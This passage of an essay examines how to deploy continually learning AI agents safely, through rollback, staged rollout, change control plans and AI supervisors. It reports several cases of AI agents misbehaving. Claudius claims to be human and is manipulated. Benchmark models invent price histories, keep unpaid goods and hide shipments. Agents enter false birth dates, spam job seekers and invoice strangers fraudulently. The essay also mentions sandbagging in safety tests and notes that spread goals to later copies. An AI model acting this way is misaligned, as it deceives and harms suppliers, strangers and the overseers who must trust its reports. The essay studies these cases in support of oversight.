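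Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Fazl Barez, who wrote the Oxford article, propose testing how a system changes over time. Evaluators would put copies of the system through long simulated careers, some with ordinary users and some with people trying to corrupt it. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to test each copy's abilities and behaviour. They could then train a second program on the results to predict how a copy in real use will change, and pause its learning or undo some of it before that copy becomes dangerous.

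For the clinic, this might mean running 20 copies through six simulated months each. If all 20 remain safe, the chance that another copy would go wrong could still be as high as 14%. The number of renewals in each simulation hardly affects this estimate, because a copy that goes wrong counts as one failure whether it has handled 1,000 renewals or 100,000.

Such predictions may also be impossible for some systems. As with the weather, tiny differences between two copies could grow until they behave very differently. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might reveal only the harmless ones. No number of good runs can rule out a problem that a single bad run would reveal. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict, and to start testing today's agents that have memory to find out how serious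 these obstacles are.

### The case for continual learning

Freezing an agent has risks too. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should keep learning if it can't find a perfect strategy in advance but still receives a useful measure of its success. The world will change, partly because of the agent's own actions, people will change its goals, and situations will arise that its training never covered. A frozen agent gets worse until somebody retrains it, and then gets worse again.

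Their examples come from large businesses. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type, handles more than 400 million requests a day and collects data for its next update every one and a half to two hours. Learning from users led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the taxi company Lyft began using a system that continually learns how to match drivers with passengers. The system added more than $30 million a year in revenue and shortened pickup times. Lyft first tested it by alternating between it and the old system.

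These results show that continual learning can work where feedback is fast and most mistakes do little harm, but not that it beats frequent retraining with a check before each release. Part of Cursor's higher acceptance rate may come from withholding doubtful suggestions, much as an agent can improve its record by referring difficult patients elsewhere.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the safety objection to constant learning by arguing that a fixed agent isn't a safe alternative, because it either deteriorates or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback that can take over if the agent behaves unexpectedly. But an operator can also retrain the agent on a schedule. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of learning and object mainly that people decide when and how it happens, but in a clinic that human decision is a useful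 safeguard.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a frozen agent's failure rate rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points over a month. At 10,000 renewals a day, this would cause about 150 extra failures before the next checked update. An unchecked update that raised the failure rate by one percentage point for a month would cause 3,000. Even if constant learning prevented all the deterioration, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an update was below 5% a month. The position paper limits its claim to agents with trustworthy feedback, and the clinic's feedback on kidney damage is late and incomplete. Constant learning would make more sense for scheduling appointments, because the clinic knows the same day whether the patient came.

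### Shared and unreadable memories

If copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's mistake can quickly spread to the rest. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread this way as well as facts. An agent that wants to influence the future has a reason to leave notes that make later copies want the same, so such goals could spread more easily than others. The essay cites chatbot personas that have persuaded users to share the prompts that recreate them. A prescribing agent is far from that case, but an ordinary bad habit can spread without any such motive.

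The clinic can slow the spread of harmful lessons by keeping each new lesson in the copy that learned it until someone has checked it. Suppose 200 copies each handle 50 renewals a day. In a week, a harmful lesson could affect up to 350 renewals if it stays in one copy, and up to 70,000 if all the copies receive it at once.

An agent's memory is much easier to check if it is written in plain language. A pharmacist who reads "skip the kidney question for regular patients" can delete the line. If the agent has learned the same rule through changes to its weights, nobody can reliably find it or remove it without affecting something else. This is why the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats stored notes as a much smaller problem than weight changes. But readable notes help only if someone reads them, and an agent may write hundreds a day. Software could send a pharmacist only the notes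 that remove a check or widen the agent's discretion. Testers can't easily imitate the memory an agent builds up over months of real work, so they should test copies of the working agent with its actual notes.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes benefits of continual learning. Readable memories show what an agent has come to believe as well as what it does, and an agent that learns quickly can learn quickly from a correction. A monitor could approve each piece of work before the agent learns from it, so that the agent doesn't learn from its worst mistakes.

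### Rolling back

Rolling back to an earlier version is the usual remedy for a bad update. To do this, the clinic has to save the whole agent, including its model, memory, instructions and tools. If it restores only the old model, that model may read notes written by the newer one and repeat the same mistake. The clinic should rehearse a rollback before it needs one, because the pharmacy's software may have changed since the old version was in use, and the old version may no longer work with it.

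Rolling back also discards good lessons. If the clinic finds a harmful lesson a month after it entered the agent's memory, a full rollback loses a month of learning. A log of where each lesson came from lets the clinic remove only the harmful lesson and anything the agent derived from it. Until the clinic has traced all of these, restoring the old version is safer.

The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports Altman's warning that a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. People can keep their copies and remove the safeguards, so a developer that plans to publish weights needs stronger evidence beforehand that the model is safe than one that can switch its model off.

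### Approving changes in advance

Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how these plans apply to AI. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make a change without a new application if it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests.

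A plan for the clinic's agent might allow retraining on recent renewals, provided that the new version does no worse than the approved one for any group of drugs. The plan wouldn't let the agent start prescribing new drugs, because that would change the purpose the FDA had approved. The FDA expects the changes to be specific and few enough to test properly. That is easier for a program that reads one type of scan than for an agent built on a general-purpose model, because replacing the model can change thousands of behaviours that the plan doesn't list.

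The tests in a plan can also become less reliable as the manufacturer tries more versions. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. It helps to use new test cases for each serious candidate and to limit the number of attempts.

Small declines can also add up. If each version is allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could add two points to the failure rate without breaking the rule. The manufacturer should therefore compare every new version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. The law already takes this approach when another company seeks clearance for a similar device. That company must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under the plan.

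## Applying the method to management and research

Most of the clinic's renewals turn out well or badly within 30 days, and nearly everyone agrees on which they were. Someone who manages staff or chooses research projects may wait years for a result, which also depends on colleagues, competitors and luck. These decisions seldom repeat, and sensible people can disagree about whether one was good.

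Suppose 80% of the people a good manager hires are still doing well after a year, compared with 70% for a mediocre manager. Each manager would have to hire about 290 people to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At ten hires a year, that would take 29 years. An agent that hires for many companies could reach 290 in a week, but the companies would differ, and it would still take a year to see how the hires turned out.

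### Substitutes for late outcomes

In management and research, an operator can still run the agent in shadow mode, cap its spending, leave irreversible decisions to people and save old versions. But learning curves, the 3/n rule and CUSUM charts all rely on counting results, so they need outcomes that can be counted sooner.

Graders can mark a decision before anyone knows how it turned out, since people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. They see only the information the agent had at the time and check, for example, whether a management agent compared several suppliers or a research agent ran a control experiment. Two graders should mark each decision separately. If experienced managers agree with each other on only 70% of decisions, a pass mark of 90% agreement is too high.

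The agent can also make forecasts, which the operator scores later. Write f for the probability that the agent gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A common measure, the Brier score, is

(f − o)²,

averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. An agent that gives a 90% chance to an on-time delivery scores 0.01 if the delivery is on time and 0.81 if it's late. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single decision to launch a product can produce a dozen forecasts about costs, complaints and dates, and some of these will come due within weeks.

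An agent can improve its forecasting score by influencing the events it forecasts. For example, an agent that forecasts a 99% chance that the flour will last until Friday can ensure that it does by buying far too much. The operator should therefore choose the questions, ask about waste as well as shortages, and ask the staff the same questions for comparison. Good forecasts also don't guarantee good decisions, since an agent may accurately predict how badly a plan will go without having a better one.

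### Project Vend

The best-documented trial of an AI agent as a manager is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents businesses to run and studies the results, restocked the shelves. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius kept notes.

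The shop lost money, often through mistakes that a grader could have spotted the same day. When Anthropic's staff began ordering tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its largest loss came from selling a batch for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from the fridge next to the shop, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. For two days it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this.

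Claudius also didn't reliably learn. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount was unwise because almost all of its customers worked for Anthropic, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Most of that month wasn't a learning phase on the definition used here, because the results were not improving with experience.

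Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which Claudius had newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5), new instructions and better tools. It could now track its customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a human before buying anything. A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business also added machines in New York and London.

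The shop made a profit every week from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Some merchandise earned margins above 40%, though the shop's own branded hats sold at a heavy loss. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

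Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which American law has banned since 1958. It tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to step in.

*The Wall Street Journal* then tried the system in its newsroom. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on an order. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The spending cap didn't prevent this because a limit on purchases doesn't restrict what an agent can give away.

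### An AI supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash as the shop's chief executive partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, but Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Seymour.

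The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Suppose Claudius gets 10% of prices wrong, and Seymour, checking them, also misjudges 10%. After the check, 1% of prices will be wrong if their mistakes are unrelated, but 8% will be if Seymour shares 80% of Claudius's mistakes. Until Anthropic changed their instructions, the agents also distracted each other, sometimes spending the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

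AI supervision works better when the supervisor has a narrow question to answer, as the automatic check for dangerous commands in Claude Code did. It also helps to give the supervisor information that the worker lacks, such as the latest stock count. Using another company's model may help a little, though different models often make the same mistakes. An operator can measure how well the supervision works by planting errors, as the clinic does with its pharmacists, and shouldn't count an AI supervisor as a safeguard until it has caught a good share of them.

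### Experience, models and tools

Project Vend can't show how much Claudius improved through experience, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and its customers, Anthropic's staff, had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures and tools, while *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs credits better models. Settling this would require running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

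Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a clearer example of an agent that fails to learn. The agent, Mona, took charge of purchasing and staff in April 2026. In its first two weeks, it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that Mona completely forgot its past orders once they no longer fitted in its context. An agent like that can place a thousand orders without gaining any lasting experience.

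By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Google's Gemini to GPT-5.5. The barista said the manager had changed with the model (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). Mona had been easygoing, but now it counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't bought cinnamon buns, which it had forgotten to order. By then the café had lost about 94% of its starting 300,000 kronor, roughly $28,000, some of it on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

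An operator can separate the effect of experience from that of a model change by giving the same new decisions to four copies of the agent: the old and new models, each with and without the notes the agent has built up. Suppose graders approve 70% of the old model's decisions without notes and 74% with them, compared with 82% and 83% for the new model. Experience then raised approval by four percentage points for the old model and one for the new, while changing the model raised it by twelve points without notes and nine with them. An operator with these results should spend less on live practice and more on testing new versions.

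### Simulated profits and real losses

Andon Labs also simulates the same kind of work in *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

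The best score has risen by about $822 a month as new models have been released. Every model starts over with $500, so this improvement comes from replacing models and doesn't show whether a model improves with practice. A newer model can also score lower. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for its predecessor, Opus 5, although results vary enough between runs that the gap could be due to chance.

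All three models in that test deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark scores only the final balance, so it counts successful fraud as good management. A company that judges its purchasing agent by savings alone would make the same mistake.

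Agents have done much worse with real businesses than with simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models each started five small online businesses in late November 2026, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, without human help. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, before the cost of running the models, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), which also gives the rules. Few new businesses would be profitable after three days, so these losses are weak evidence of how the agents would do over a year. The agents also had to find their own customers, whereas a simulated vending machine comes with them.

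Ranking the agents by profit over three days favored one that did little. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because its spending was low, though it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business, mostly through advertising. Gemini 4 Neon came last and twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude refused to do. The profit figures don't reflect either behavior.

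Agents with fewer rules have harmed strangers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. One collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Another, blocked by its email providers, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices.

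Agents also manage people in some of these trials. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna under $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, and Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day (SFist, 2026). In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though it had lost track of its own lateness policy until someone reminded it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Human review is right for a decision so hard to undo, but the reviewers should also have asked whether anyone had told the worker the rule.

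### Research agents

How well anyone can check a research agent's work depends on what it produces. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, and a colleague can rerun an experiment or test a program on data the agent never saw. There is no such test for the agent's choice of what to study. A supervisor can ask the agent to predict each experiment's result before running it, score the predictions, and have an independent team repeat a random 5% of the experiments. An agent whose results often fail to repeat needs closer supervision, even if its ideas are interesting.

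This checking takes time. If an agent doubles the number of hypotheses a laboratory proposes but doesn't speed up its experiments, testing becomes the bottleneck and the backlog of untested ideas grows.

Testing more ideas can also produce more false discoveries. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, with a test that detects 80% of true ideas and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. It will confirm about 8 true ideas and 4 or 5 false ones. If an agent then supplies 1,000 ideas, of which only 20 are true, the same test will confirm about 16 true ideas and 49 false ones. About three-quarters of the findings will be wrong, even though the number of true ones has doubled. The laboratory should therefore require stronger evidence for each finding before it lets the agent propose more ideas.

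A model can get poor results because it lacks skill or because it is deliberately underperforming, as some models have done in safety tests.

### An illustrative rollout plan for a purchasing agent

The following plan is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A catering company's buyers place 200 routine orders a week, worth an average of $200 each. The company wants an AI agent to take over most of them. A *bad* order is one that wastes at least $50, for example through overbuying or a late delivery. Bad orders waste $100 on average and make up 4% of the buyers' orders. A *serious failure* is an order that breaks the law, deceives a supplier or leaves a kitchen unable to serve food. It takes six weeks to find out how an order turned out.

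**Estimated harm.** After trying the agent on old orders, the company guesses that 12% of the agent's first orders would be bad, 8 percentage points more than the buyers' rate. By the throughput rule, letting the agent place every order from the start would cause 200 × 6 × 0.08 = 96 extra bad orders before the first results arrived, costing $9,600. If the true excess is between 4 and 10 points, the cost is between $4,800 and $12,000.

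During a six-week shadow period, the buyers place all 1,200 orders while the agent records what it would have bought. The two differ significantly on 180 orders. Graders who don't know which choice is whose find the agent's bad in 96 of these cases and the buyer's bad in 36. The agent thus makes 60 more bad choices in 1,200 orders, a gap of 5 percentage points (probably between 3 and 7), which puts its own rate of bad choices at about 9%. The company had set a limit of 6 points on this gap for going live. The agent also forecasts whether each of the buyers' deliveries will arrive on time. Since 85% do, always answering 85% would give a Brier score of about 0.128, which the agent has to beat.

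The agent then moves through four live stages. It stays in each one until six weeks after the last order that counts towards the test. During the waits after stages 2 and 3, buyers go back to approving its orders in advance.

| Stage | Orders that count | Review | Weekly spending cap | To move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300, at 50 a week | A buyer approves every order | $12,000 | At most 15 bad orders and no serious failures |
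| 2 | 300, at 50 a week | A buyer reads 20% the same day | $12,000 | The same |
| 3 | 600, at 100 a week | A buyer reads 10% the same day | $24,000 | At most 30 bad orders and no serious failures |
| 4 | 180 a week from then on | A buyer reads 5% the same day | $43,000 | Yearly renewal |

**Spending caps.** No order may exceed $500 without approval. Because agents can do damage without placing large orders, a buyer must also approve new suppliers, contracts longer than 30 days, returns, and a third order to the same supplier in one week. In the first two stages, someone checks the total every Friday, so the agent can waste at most $12,000 on orders between checks. In stage 4, the company checks the total daily and caps it at $9,000 a day.

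**Review.** Approving 50 orders a week at five minutes each takes about four hours. The company plants 30 errors in stage 1, and the buyers catch 18, or 60%. If 9% of the agent's orders are bad, about 3.6% would still be bad after review, slightly fewer than when the buyers work alone. But 30 errors are a small sample, so the true catch rate could be as low as 42%. In that case 5.2% would be bad after review, about four more in every 300 orders than when the buyers work alone. A second AI model also checks each order against the stock count and the last price paid. It can send an order to a buyer but can't approve one.

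**Promotion.** Orders that a buyer rightly stopped count against the agent. At a 9% error rate, it will make about 27 bad orders in its first 300 and almost certainly fail the first test. It receives the buyers' corrections the same day, so it may do much better on the next 300. An agent as good as the buyers would pass about 85% of the time, and one with twice their error rate about 3%. Before stage 2, the agent must also resist all 50 tricks tried by colleagues posing as suppliers, such as false invoices and invented agreements.

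By the 3/n rule, if the agent handles 300 orders without a serious failure, its serious failure rate is probably below 1%. Stage 2 adds another 300 orders and stage 3 adds 600, and each stage could bring up to 3 serious failures. If none occur, the record after stage 3 is 1,200 orders and the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.25%. If the agent passes its second test in stage 1 and every later test on the first try, it reaches stage 4 in week 49.

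Any serious failure returns that kind of order to advance approval the same day. The company also keeps a CUSUM chart, with a threshold of 4.5, set to detect a doubling of the odds of a bad order from a baseline rate of 4%. A signal from the chart returns all the agent's orders to advance approval. The chart would give a false alarm about once in 10,000 orders, or roughly once a year in stage 4, and would detect a real doubling after about 270 orders. Including the six-week wait, this delay would result in around 50 extra bad orders and $5,000 in costs. The trial ends if the agent fails the stage 1 test three times.

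When the supplier offers a new model, the company first runs it on the 1,200 shadow orders. If graders find it worse than the old version, the company keeps the old one. Otherwise the new version starts at the old version's stage and is credited with half its record. In stage 4, halving the record raises the upper limit on serious failures from 0.25% to 0.5%. Buyers approve the new version's first 60 orders, about two days' work, and read any note in the agent's memory that would remove a check.

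### Where a critic would attack the plan

The right pace depends on how often serious failures happen and how much each one costs. If each order takes a buyer 15 minutes, an agent placing 180 a week saves 45 hours, worth $1,800 at $40 an hour. Holding the agent back for most of a year could therefore cost far more than the $9,600 the company was afraid of losing. But after stage 1, the rate of serious failures could still be 1%, or nearly two a week at full volume. At that rate, failures would cost more than the agent saves if each one cost over $1,000. If the true rate is 0.1%, the break-even cost is $10,000 per failure. This plan is probably too slow for a company that sells stationery, but not for one that buys food for people with allergies.

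A statistician would object that the promotion test too often passes agents that are worse than the buyers. An agent with a 6% rate of bad orders, 1.5 times the buyers' rate, passes more than a quarter of the time and has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A larger sample would fix this but take longer. Bad orders also aren't independent, since one supplier's strike can spoil twenty of them, so 300 orders provide less information than the calculation assumes.

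During the shadow period, no supplier answers the agent's messages, so the company can't see how the agent negotiates or whether it lies until its first live order. This gap matters more in purchasing than in prescribing. Suppliers also adapt. Anthropic's staff spent months looking for ways to exploit Claudius, and real suppliers have more to gain. The company should therefore repeat the 50-trick test every few months with new tricks, and ask suppliers whether the agent has kept its word.

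The buyers may grade the agent too harshly because it could replace them, and the manager who chose it may grade it too generously. Someone from outside the purchasing department should do the grading.

Routine purchasing is also about the easiest management job to measure. Deciding which buyers to promote would be much harder, because the company makes only a handful of these decisions a year and has no agreed definition of a bad one. The buyers also couldn't opt out. No reasonable number of stages would produce enough evidence to let an agent make promotion decisions, so it should stay at stage 1, proposing them for a person to make.
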